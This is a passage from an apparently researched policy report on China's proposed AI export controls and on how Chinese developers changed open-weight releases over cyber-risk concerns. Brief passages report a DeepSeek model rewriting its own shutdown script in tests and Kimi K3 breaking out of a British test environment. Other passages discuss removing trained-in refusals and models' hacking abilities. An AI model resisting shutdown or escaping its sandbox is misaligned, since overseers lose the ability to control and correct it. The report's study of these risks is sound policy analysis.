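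Some developers may close their best models even if Beijing doesn't require it. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that Moonshot's researchers favoured open release, while its marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models. The article predicts that open and closed models will coexist. If companies stop publishing their best weights for business reasons, Beijing will give up little by requiring them to keep those weights private.

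### What would change Beijing's decision?

The benefits of openness are spread among companies, diplomats and users, while the harms would fall heavily on what ChinaTalk calls a "paranoid security state". That gives the security services a strong reason to press for limits, and no single group that benefits from openness has as much to lose. But Matt Sheehan argues that openness has too many political advantages for the Party to abandon it, according to The Strategist.

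In July, four of ChinaTalk's writers estimated how Beijing would respond when a Chinese company developed a model as capable as Mythos:

| Response | Range of estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Let the company publish it with little interference | 20–45% | 32.5% |
| Give ministries and trusted companies access first, then widen it gradually | 25–65% | 45% |
| Keep the model secret within laboratories and government | 10–45% | 22.5% |

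GLM-5.3 was an early test the next month, at least for building exploits. Its staged release began like the second scenario, but Z.ai then published the full weights. Matching Mythos Preview was therefore not enough to make Beijing stop a release. By then the best American models were considerably stronger, so officials may have thought GLM-5.3 added little to the danger.

The October export proposal suggests that Beijing does not need a catastrophe to start preparing limits. The commerce ministry published it on 16 October, the day before Vapor Panda began using ARTEX, so that campaign cannot have been the reason. But the proposal leaves room for open releases, so it falls well short of a ban. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets it as Beijing making clear that it can shut off the flow of models, though it is not doing so now.

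Analysts differ on what would make Beijing go further. Uren thinks hacking that embarrasses the Party would do it. Trivium points to the use of an open Mythos-class model against China, or against other countries that then hold China responsible. Webster would look for attackers who have the skill, resources and motive to hurt China and lack only a good enough open model. He also thinks even a laboratory demonstration that AI can help create a dangerous pathogen might move China's leaders. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations told Webster that a major incident could make officials stop the most advanced open releases, though Webster notes that they might still allow less advanced ones.

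Beijing might have the strongest reason to restrict releases if a Chinese model overtook the American ones. Officials could then no longer wait for the United States to meet each danger first, or assume that China's strongest adversary already had a better model. ChinaTalk's founder, Jordan Schneider, doubts that Xi would give away a world-leading cyberweapon for good publicity. Beijing might then keep the model closed so that its own hackers could use it, whatever it said about safety.

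## What would the export controls proposed in October 2026 restrict?

Announcement 48 would ban exports of some AI hacking technology and require a licence to send the core technology of China's largest and highest-ranked models abroad. Chinese developers could probably still publish the weights of most models, because the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) promises a nearly automatic licence for open-source releases. That promise does not cover banned technology, and it is unclear whether a general-purpose model that is very good at hacking would count as banned.

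### The summer meetings

Reuters reported in July that MOFCOM was holding talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about foreign access to AI models. The talks had begun in June and covered both open and closed models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026). The state planning agency was also involved, and officials had decided nothing by late July.

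The Wall Street Journal reported that officials were considering a stricter review before each release, according to a 10 July summary by the Hong Kong outlet Sing Tao Headline. If the review found sensitive technology, the developer would have to delay publication and limit access for some users, including foreign companies. Officials feared that competitors or malicious actors would use freely shared Chinese technology against China, through cyberwarfare or biological weapons. They also worried about losing trade secrets, since Western laboratories had already adopted a Chinese technique for using computing power more efficiently. The Financial Times reported that MOFCOM was consulting AI and semiconductor companies about controls on models, training data and chip designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

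The October draft is much closer to the second account. It covers models, chip designs and training data, but it doesn't require a safety review before release or restrict users inside China.

### What MOFCOM would ban and what it would license

MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed the changes as additions to the export catalogue, which officials introduced in 2001 and revised in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025, according to Global Times. Recent additions mostly concerned industries in which other countries depend on China. For example, the July 2025 revision added battery manufacturing. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interprets this as a sign that China is confident of leading the world in that industry. AI models would be an unusual addition because the best ones are American.

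The proposed controls would ban the export of six of the 23 AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, which worked from the Chinese annex. The table combines its account with an English list from another law firm, Akin.

| Subject | Export banned | Licence required |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | AI for cyberattacks and for generating and mutating malware, if it meets set thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities, above set benchmarks |
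| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" and offered as services | Models trained on "important data" and offered as services; core technology of models that meet any of three thresholds |
| AI agents | High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Agent technology for planning, using tools and working with other agents, above set thresholds |
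| Fake and hidden content | Certain systems for verifying whether content is authentic, with at least 95% accuracy | Deepfake detectors with at least 98% accuracy; technology for hiding data in images and video |
| Chips and computing | None | Some designs for AI and memory chips; technology for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |
| Speech and language | None | High-performing voice identification and translation of Chinese and minority languages |

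Only the first row is about helping people break into computers.

### Two points on which reports conflict

Training on "important data" would be enough to make a model restricted, though some reports say it matters only for very large models. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat it as a separate test, so a small model trained on important data could need a licence.

In the annex, the words "core" and "important" describe the training data. China's data laws use "core data" for the information most sensitive to national security and "important data" for the category below it. One industry researcher mistakenly applied the words to the models, telling Global Times that "core large models" would be prohibited and "important large models" restricted.

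The important-data test has two exceptions. The first applies when important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data. To qualify, the developer must also take security measures and ensure that the model doesn't reproduce the data or substantially improve anyone's ability to develop core technologies in the relevant field. The second exception covers important data that anyone can lawfully obtain from public sources. Neither exception exempts a model from the tests for large models.

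This part of the draft will be hard to enforce, because officials cannot tell from a model's weights what share of its training data was important. MOFCOM would have to rely on developers' records, and most of the companies that police inspected had problems with their training data. El Español's *¿Qué lecciones debería extraer Europa del creciente control que China ejerce* (2026), an opinion article, suggests that most advanced Chinese models were probably trained on all available data, including sensitive data. If so, the ban could cover far more than MOFCOM intends, though ordinary web pages would fall under the exception for public data.

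Akin lists two separate bans under the cyber controls. One covers AI that could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence and core government systems, and the other covers agents that serve those systems. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News says the ban on agents applies to those "specially or mainly" for such uses. Two Global Times articles also appear to disagree about the cyber controls, because each describes a different ban.

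The first ban is meant to keep weapons away from attackers. The second is presumably meant to stop foreigners from obtaining the AI that helps run China's most sensitive systems, and perhaps from learning to defeat it. An agent that schedules power grid repairs might fall under the second ban even if it couldn't hack anything.

How the first ban applies to general-purpose models is less clear. An ordinary chatbot is not "malicious code generation technology", but a strong coding model can write working exploits. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advises companies to consider a product's functions and intended use as well as its technical scores, which suggests that a model built for hacking is more likely to fall under the ban than a general model with the same abilities. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, so a successor might need a licence under the vulnerability-discovery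 item. If MOFCOM also classed the successor as malware technology, Z.ai could not export its weights at all.

### The three thresholds for large models

A model's core technology would need an export licence if the model met any one of these conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic calculations, such as a multiplication) to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
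- Its abilities are at a "global leading level", which the annex defines as a place in the world top ten.

"Core technology" includes the weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture designs and methods for making training and use more efficient. A company that sent only its training methods abroad would therefore need a licence.

The figure of 10^26 also appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and in the AI Diffusion rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration rescinded that May, and it remains in a California law, according to ChinaTalk. Chinese officials knew the Diffusion rule, since a MOFCOM website carried a Chinese digest of it, CCID's *人工智能扩散框架* (2025). The digest notes that the American controls applied to closed weights, whereas MOFCOM's draft also covers open weights.

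For now, the 10^26 threshold would restrict no published Chinese model. The largest Chinese training runs as of October used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI that ChinaTalk cites. The parameter threshold matters more because Epoch counts four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Meituan have none that large, but each has a model near or above 1 trillion, and ChinaTalk expects their next ones to exceed 2 trillion.

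A model can pass the second threshold while falling far short of the first because many Chinese developers use a "mixture of experts", a design in which only a small part of the model works on each piece of text. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as

6 × active parameters × tokens of training text.

One of the Qwen models has 2.4 trillion parameters, and its name indicates that about 95 billion are active at a time. Training it on 35 trillion tokens would take roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. If all its parameters were active, training on the same tokens would take about 5 × 10^26, well above the threshold. Chinese companies are short of chips, so they have good reason to build large models that take relatively little compute to train, and a rule based only on operations would not cover those models.

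A limit on parameter count is easy to check but also easy to avoid, because a developer could stop at 1.9 trillion parameters and lose little. A model's parameter count also doesn't measure how well it can hack. GLM-5.3, the best Chinese open-weight model at building exploits, is below both numerical thresholds.

The top-ten test could cover such a model, because it allows rankings of "specialised" abilities as well as overall performance. It could also cover models that are not dangerous, because the possible rankings include global usage, safety and training efficiency. A cheap, fairly weak model could need a licence because many people use it, and, taken literally, the test would also require one for a model ranked among the ten safest in the world. MOFCOM would accept results from mainstream Chinese and foreign testing organisations and large industrial platforms, but it does not name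 any.

Because the ranking applies at the time of export, a model might need a licence in March but not in June. This makes some sense, since there is less reason to protect a model that has fallen behind. MOFCOM also promises to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, according to the questions and answers that ITHome reprinted. But a developer could not know in advance whether its next model would be covered, because that would depend partly on what rivals released in the meantime.

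### What would count as an export?

MOFCOM would treat the same restricted model differently depending on how it reached foreign users.

| What the company does | How MOFCOM would treat it |
|---|---|
| Serves foreign customers through an API, app, website or online software | Not a technology export |
| Supplies a lightweight version that runs on the user's device | Not a technology export |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Export; automatic licence available |
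| Gives a foreign customer the weights to run independently | Export; ordinary licence needed |
| Publishes new weights as open source | Export; automatic licence available |
| Sends abroad technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

The exclusion for devices may be wider than it looks. Phone makers want small models that work offline, and MOFCOM evidently wants to let Chinese companies supply them. But MOFCOM has not defined "lightweight" in detail, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns that a compressed model on a laptop may be treated differently from a full set of weights labelled as a device model.

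The controls would apply even if a company kept ownership of the restricted weights. If Alibaba copied them from Hangzhou to its own servers in Singapore, that would be an export even though no foreigner had received them. Licensing them to a foreign bank would also be an export.

According to Akin, the exclusion for public technology applies to every AI item, including the banned ones. El Español says that published models would be exempt only if they had not been trained on sensitive data, but Akin's account of the draft has no such condition. The exclusion covers only what the developer has published, so Moonshot, which has published Kimi K3's weights, would still need a licence to send any secret training code for the model abroad.

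The exclusion also gives developers a reason to publish sooner. ChinaTalk points out that a company with a nearly finished model above the thresholds could permanently avoid the controls on that model by publishing it before the final rule.

### Automatic licences for open releases

MOFCOM says that open-source releases and certain other exports would benefit from "automatic licensing and other measures" and could be exported more or less as soon as the company reported them. An automatic licence is closer to a notification than to an ordinary export licence, which officials can refuse. The same treatment would cover joint research that uses foreign resources, the manufacture of Chinese-designed chips abroad and work on international standards.

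If MOFCOM keeps this promise, the controls would not restrict most open releases. Many models are below the thresholds, and the rules don't cover weights that are already published. A new model above the thresholds would normally need only a form to get an automatic licence. El Español concludes instead that foreigners could use new open-weight models only on Chinese clouds. This follows from the general rule, under which a download is an export and an API call is not, but it ignores the automatic licence.

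Foreign users still have some reason to worry. MOFCOM has not released all the details of its automatic licences, and Akin says only that they "may be available". It is also unclear which releases would count as open source. A strict definition would exclude many models that people call open, because they come with commercial conditions or their training data is private.

The present draft would add little restriction, but it would make future restriction easier even if the licence were truly automatic. MOFCOM would know about a powerful release before it happened, and officials could ask the developer to wait. They could later make the licence harder to get, without creating a new system, by removing open releases from the list of exports that qualify for automatic licensing.

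The arrangement is odd as a cyber-safety measure. A company would need an ordinary licence to sell its weights to one German carmaker, but would get an automatic licence to release them to everyone, including criminals. If it failed to get the ordinary licence, it could apparently publish the weights and let the carmaker download them. MOFCOM might not allow this in practice, but the different licensing treatment suggests that officials were thinking more about commercial transfers than about anonymous misuse.

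Only restricted technologies qualify for automatic licences. The bans on malware technology and models trained on core data have no equivalent exception for a new open release, so a developer whose model fell under either ban could not rely on the promise to support open source. These bans are the part of the draft that could stop a dangerous model from being published.

### The registration duty already in force

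The proposed bans and licence requirements are not yet in force. Since 16 October, however, companies have had to register with MOFCOM before exporting any technology on the list. This requirement also covers exports that were already under way, and it lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision that came with such a requirement.

Four kinds of transaction require registration:

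- transferring ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling intellectual property;
- authorising its use abroad, for example by licensing model weights;
- letting a foreign entity become the owner or actual controller of technology in China;
- anything else that MOFCOM later specifies.

The third would cover deals like Meta's purchase of Manus, which Chinese officials had to undo through a security review. ChinaTalk expects a similar deal to need an export licence under the revised catalogue.

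The company must decide for itself whether its technology is on the list. It then reports the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value of the export, among other details, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). Registration gives MOFCOM this information but no formal veto over the export.

The duty to register exports may cover open releases, but Akin considers its scope unsettled. A developer posting weights on Hugging Face has no particular recipient or sale price to report. However, an open licence authorises foreigners to use the technology, and the registration form has a space for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. A cautious company would probably register a large open release.

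### Three models under the draft

Three models can illustrate how the proposed rules would work. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights are public. The other two are hypothetical future releases, a 1-trillion-parameter model that is good at hacking and a 3-trillion-parameter model whose developer has deliberately reduced its cyber ability. In this example, neither hypothetical model was trained on core or important data, and each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

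| | Kimi K3 | Future 1-trillion-parameter model | Future 3-trillion-parameter model with reduced cyber ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does its size trigger the controls? | Yes, but its published weights are exempt | No | Yes |
| Could a ranking trigger them? | Not for the published weights | Yes, if it is in a relevant world top ten | Its size already does |
| Could the cyber items apply? | Not to the published weights | Yes, if it meets their thresholds | Less likely |
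| Can the developer publish the weights? | It already has | Freely, unless a ranking or cyber item applies | Probably, with an automatic licence |
| Can foreigners use it through an API? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The smaller model could be more dangerous than the larger one and still need no licence. Its release would depend on whether MOFCOM applied the ranking test or the cyber items to it. If only the vulnerability-discovery item applied, an automatic licence should again be available. Only the malware item would stop publication.

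Reducing the third model's hacking ability would not exempt it from the size test. Its developer would need the same licence even after removing all malware from the training data. Reducing that ability could still help the developer by making a ban on the model less likely. The draft therefore gives developers a reason to weaken a model's cyber skills only if the model is strong enough to risk falling under the malware item.

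### Safety, secrets or bargaining power?

MOFCOM's stated reason for the hacking controls fits the items they cover well. A tool that keeps rewriting malware to escape detection has few peaceful uses, and banning its export would keep some such tools from foreign criminals. For vulnerability discovery, which defenders need as much as attackers do, MOFCOM proposes a licence rather than a ban. This distinction suggests that whoever drafted the controls considered how hacking tools work. Newspapers reported fears of cyber misuse in July, so MOFCOM probably didn't invent the reason afterwards.

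Cyber safety does not explain most of the proposed controls. Better translation of minority languages, for example, would not help anyone attack a power station. ChinaTalk attributes the controls on frontier models, chips and computing clusters mainly to intellectual property concerns, and those on training data, hacking and minority languages mainly to state security. The thresholds for large models support this view, since they are based on size and prestige rather than the ability to do harm.

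Trade professor Cui Fan told Global Times that the catalogue protects China's economic and technological interests and stops others from "cherry-picking" its advanced technologies. A commentary in HK01 argues that China has moved from worrying about being cut off to guarding its "core family assets". According to the commentary, the real target is a buyer who acquires both a whole technology platform and its ownership. This would explain why MOFCOM singles out foreign takeovers and secret training methods but leaves APIs unrestricted.

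But protecting secrets is also an incomplete explanation. API access lets foreign competitors train their own models on a Chinese model's answers, a practice called distillation, and an open release gives away even more. MOFCOM seems willing to accept both losses because it wants foreigners to keep using Chinese AI.

Bargaining with the United States is a third possible motive. HK01 describes the controls as leverage against American limits on semiconductors, and United Daily News presents them as a counterattack. The timing fits this motive, because Chinese agencies also issued new controls within the same week on items related to drones, tunnel-boring machines and dredgers. MOFCOM denies that the catalogue targets any country and calls the revision routine. MOFCOM also promises extra help with exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which looks more like diplomacy than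 cyber safety because hackers in member countries are as dangerous as hackers elsewhere.

AI models give China much less bargaining power than rare earths do. American companies have better models of their own and can keep using the Chinese ones they have already downloaded. A threat to withhold new models would matter more to American start-ups on tight budgets and to countries without strong models. It may also matter in future if China catches up.

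Cyber safety is therefore a believable motive for the malware and vulnerability items but a weak one for the large-model controls, which are the most likely to affect open releases. The large-model controls could still serve safety alongside MOFCOM's other aims, because a licence system for valuable models would also be useful if one of them later turned out to be dangerous.

### Since the consultation closed

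Days after the comment period ended on 15 November, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) defended the proposal against foreign critics and repeated that open-source releases would get automatic licences. This suggests that officials had not decided to drop that promise, although a state newspaper's commentary doesn't bind MOFCOM.

MOFCOM does not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies*, which the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer posted on 3 December, still describes the controls as a proposal. MOFCOM published a draft of the 2025 revision that January and finished it in July, and the 2023 revision took almost a year. At a similar pace, the AI controls would become final between about May and October 2027, although MOFCOM could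 move faster if it considered them urgent.

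## How have Chinese developers changed what they release?

No Chinese rule yet stops a developer from publishing a model because it is good at hacking. But between August and December 2026, four leading Chinese companies changed how they released a strong model, and DeepSeek set conditions for releasing its future models.

| Developer | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | August | Reviewed GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws, then published the weights |
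| Moonshot | Late October | Removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, then published the weights |
| Tencent | Early November | Reduced the cyber abilities of Hy4 before releasing it |
| Alibaba | Mid-November | Launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights |
| DeepSeek | 3 December | Set safety conditions for publishing the weights of future models |

The dates suggest that the export controls proposed in October had less to do with these changes than it might seem.

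### Z.ai: warnings before the weights

Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, and it delayed publishing the weights rather than try to weaken the model. It gave vetted security partners access first, on 14 August. Z.ai also carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights later that month, Ding and Anderson report. Organisations warned in this way can repair the flaws before the model is publicly available.

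This head start was short because GLM-5.3 went from limited testing to free download in at most 17 days. Nearly all the flaws that Mythos Preview found in its first weeks were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model. Z.ai could also warn only about the flaws it knew of, and anyone with the weights can look for others. Z.ai's method helped the organisations it contacted but did little to limit what hackers could do with the model afterwards.

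### Moonshot: removing hacking material from training

Moonshot changed the model itself. Developers train a language model in stages, starting with a huge amount of general text. Later, in mid-training, they use more carefully chosen material, such as computer code. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts practice tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour succeeds.

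Moonshot found cyber-related content and vulnerability-research tasks in both of the later stages, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. This can easily happen by accident because a large collection of programming exercises will include some about finding bugs that attackers could use. Moonshot removed this material from the mid-training data and the practice tasks but kept the general coding content.

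Moonshot measured the effect by comparing Kimi K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without the removal, using an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws in a controlled environment. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) gives the previous model's score.

| Model | Score on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor | 33% |
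| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Similar version with the hacking material left in | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But without it, the score would have risen by 57.5 points over the previous model, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Most of the remaining improvement probably came from better general coding, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore much better at hacking than its predecessor, even though Moonshot deliberately limited its hacking ability.

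When it announced the model, Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express. How strict this limit is depends on what the frontier includes. If it includes closed American models, Moonshot could improve its open models a great deal before reaching it. If it includes only models people can already download, Moonshot would have to stay below GLM-5.3 or whichever open model is best at the time.

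Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, as planned. A month later, Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Removing the skills evidently did not make Moonshot less competitive in general, so other developers have less reason to fear doing the same. The ranking does not show whether users can restore the missing skills.

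### Tencent and Alibaba

Much less is known about Tencent's Hy4. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the model's cyber functions and that Moonshot took a similar approach, but they give no scores for Hy4. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in Hong Kong that month that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would become strong enough to do real harm. Such warnings are common at OpenAI, where Yao used to work.

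Alibaba still publishes the weights of smaller models, but not those of its flagship, Qwen4-Max. It launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November, claiming that the model rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026). Customers can use the model but can't download it. On 4 December, Alibaba published the weights of a smaller Qwen4 model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, according to the list of latest stories beside TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The smaller model's name indicates about 35 billion parameters, compared with 2.4 trillion for one of the Qwen 3.8 models.

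### DeepSeek's policy

Of the Chinese developers, DeepSeek started from the most open position. In an earlier description of its training methods, it wrote that it publicly released all its model weights under the MIT License, which lets people use and modify them freely. As recently as July, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that even the strongest models would be open, according to Russian retellings quoted in АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*.

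On 3 December DeepSeek published a 12-page document on its website, the *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*. In it, the company says it still favours open weights, but for the first time sets out when it would not publish them. By the next day the document had disappeared from the site, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which relied on copies that users had saved. The removal could mean anything from a correction to a change of mind, so the policy's status is uncertain.

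The document covers four kinds of risk:

- **Cyberattacks:** the model could carry out attacks on a large scale.
- **Chemical and biological risks:** it could make such weapons easier to design, obtain or use.
- **Harmful manipulation:** it could persuade or deceive large numbers of people, or influence people who make very important decisions.
- **Loss of control:** it could pursue goals its developers did not intend and escape human control.

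For each risk, DeepSeek would compare a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models. The result would determine what the company must do before publishing the weights.

| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analyse the risk against DeepSeek's red lines, reduce it, consider a phased release and get the ethics committee's approval |
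| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Show a documented safety margin below the red lines and get the committee's approval |

DeepSeek has five red lines across the four areas, each marking a level of risk it considers unacceptable. Each line depends on where people would use the model, who might misuse it and what the model would enable them to do. DeepSeek took the lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It sets no numerical limits and says the lines rest mainly on expert judgement, according to Actualno.

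Approval to offer a model through the website or API does not cover publishing its weights. DeepSeek would also test every candidate for open release without the filters that run on its own servers, because those filters don't come with a download. In tests Concordia AI reported the previous week, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

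Without the server's filters, the model still has the refusals that DeepSeek trained into its weights, but an attacker can remove those too. To learn what a criminal could do with the model, DeepSeek would have to test a copy retrained to stop refusing.

As 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, DeepSeek also distinguishes between what a model can do and what it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to deceive people but have no tendency to do so. This distinction is useful for judging the risk of loss of control, but it offers little protection against misuse, because anyone who downloads the weights can change the model's tendencies.

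The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The teams that evaluate a model must be independent of those that release it. That should help, but the committee includes product staff, and DeepSeek's policy gives no outsider a veto. The company calls the policy an internal framework, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026).

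### One model under the policy

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a new flagship model next spring and scores it from 0 to 100 in each area, where a higher score means more dangerous abilities. The numbers are invented.

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | New DeepSeek model | Leading closed model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 40 | 55 | 70 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 50 | 45 | 65 | L1 |
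| Manipulation | 60 | 50 | 70 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 45 | 40 | 60 | L1 |

The new model is ahead of other open models only at hacking, but that is enough to require the L2 steps. After a separate assessment, DeepSeek could first release the model on its API, with its filters running. Before publishing the weights, it would test the model without those filters and ask, for example, whether a small criminal gang could use it to shut down a hospital network. It might then remove hacking material, as Moonshot did, or let security companies try the model first, as Z.ai did. If the committee approved, DeepSeek would publish the weights and state in the model's documentation which risks it had evaluated and why it went ahead.

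If the model scored 72 at hacking, it would be at L3, and DeepSeek would have to show that the remaining risk was safely below the red line. If it couldn't, the company could postpone the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Customers might still be able to use the original through the API.

Now suppose the model scores 55 again, but Z.ai publishes an open model that scores 60 while the committee is deliberating. DeepSeek's model would drop to L1 without changing, and the company could release it after the usual assessment. This makes some sense, because a second dangerous model adds less risk when a more dangerous one is already public. But if every developer reasoned this way, each release would make the next one easier to justify. The red lines should prevent this, but a model at L1 does not need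 a red-line analysis.

The L1 rule would probably also have exempted the kind of DeepSeek model that hackers have preferred. The espionage group Vapor Panda mostly used DeepSeek's models, which are cheap but have trailed other Chinese models on hacking tests. A policy that applies only to the strongest models misses models that are dangerous because they are good enough and cost almost nothing to run.

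### What caused the changes?

Ding and Anderson describe the weaker hacking abilities of recent Chinese models as following the government's export proposal. The public did learn of the proposal first, but some of the companies must have made their decisions earlier.

| Change | When the company must have decided | Could the draft of 16 October have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's phased release | By 14 August | No |
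| Moonshot's data removal | Before the later stages of training, so probably before October | Very unlikely |
| Tencent's reduction | By early November | Only if Tencent made it late in development |
| Alibaba's decision to withhold weights | By mid-November | Yes |
| DeepSeek's policy | By 3 December | Yes |

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro about a week after the draft appeared. That was too little time for Moonshot to search its training data, train a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters without the hacking material, and compare it with another version. The draft may have influenced how Moonshot presented this work, but it could hardly have influenced the work itself.

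However, the companies could have anticipated the draft. The commerce ministry's talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai had begun in June, so Z.ai had a reason to look careful in August. But reports of the talks did not name Moonshot, and officials would presumably have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3 if they had firmly opposed the release of strong hacking models. The companies also took different measures, which makes a single order from Beijing less likely, though officials may have told them to reduce the risk and let them choose how.

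Reputation is another likely cause, especially for companies that want foreign customers. In July, government testers found Moonshot's Kimi K3 poorly safeguarded, and it also broke out of a British test environment. Moonshot's next model was the one with the hacking material removed. DeepSeek published its policy less than two months after CrowdStrike described Vapor Panda's campaign. Both companies had just received bad publicity, and a safety measure might help to repair their reputations.

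The companies may also have their own worries about the risks. DeepSeek was testing its models for severe risks by September 2025, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted in SCMP's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* (2025). That was seven months before Mythos Preview and more than a year before the export draft, and DeepSeek didn't publish the results, so publicity can't have been the motive. But such worries don't necessarily affect releases. DeepSeek kept publishing its weights, and the policy came only once officials, customers and the press were all paying attention.

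DeepSeek may also have been preparing for new rules. It promises to review the policy at least once a year and update it when regulation changes significantly, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*. Those rules could be European rather than Chinese, since the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also uses the term "systemic risk" and its four main risks are nearly the same as DeepSeek's.

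Alibaba is the best test of the safety explanation because it has changed its approach before. It kept its best Qwen 3.6 model closed, published the weights of its largest Qwen 3.8 models, and then withheld those of Qwen4-Max. Concern about AI hacking grew throughout the year, so a company acting mainly on that concern would not have become more open partway through. Commercial reasons explain the pattern better. Publishing weights attracts users, while withholding them brings in API revenue, and Alibaba can weigh the two with each generation. It still publishes small models, which attract users without competing much with the flagship. The export draft may have been the deciding factor in November, but Alibaba had withheld a flagship before the draft existed.

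No single cause therefore explains all five changes. Moonshot's is the most plausible as a safety measure, because removing the material took work and made the model worse at something customers might pay for. Alibaba's is the least plausible, since the company stood to gain from it anyway. DeepSeek's policy is harder to judge, because it commits the company to tests it could have avoided but also gives it a respectable reason to close a valuable model after years of promising openness.

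### What outsiders can verify

Anyone can test GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, because their weights are public. Testers can run Kimi K3.1 Pro and older models on the same hacking tasks to see how much it has improved. But they can't confirm that removing data lowered its score by 9.5 points, because Moonshot has not released the version that kept the data. Moonshot's comparison also means that it has built a model with stronger hacking skills than the one it published. Charles Li of the security company TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that officials regard such skills as strategic assets. If he is right, they might take an interest in the unreleased model.

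Outsiders can see that Qwen4-Max's weights have not been released, but not why. They will be able to check whether DeepSeek publishes the promised statement with each future model, but they may not see the evidence behind it, because the company does not commit to publishing its full analysis of safety margins. 刘 questions in an article whether companies will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

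Published safety tests are rare in China. In October 2026 the research company SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese AI companies had released in recent years and found published safety results for only about 31 of them (3.6%), according to Actualno. The figure may understate how often companies test their flagships, since the total probably includes many small models and minor variants. Companies can also test without publishing, as DeepSeek did in 2025. But customers and foreign governments can't check unpublished results, and rival developers can't use them to decide where to set their own limits.

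DeepSeek's next major release will be the first test of the policy. If the company releases the weights without the promised statement, it will have broken the only commitment that anyone can check.

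## Would Chinese restrictions reduce cyber harm?

Chinese restrictions would probably slow down amateurs and some criminals until each group found an equally good substitute, but do little against hackers who work for a capable state. Defenders would also go without the model while it was withheld.

### A formula for withholding

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares ways of releasing a model that both attackers and defenders could use. A developer can offer hosted access only, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, or publish immediately with or without strong safeguards. The value of each policy to society is

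W = ∫ e^(−ρt) × [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

where the integral adds up every moment from the decision onwards.

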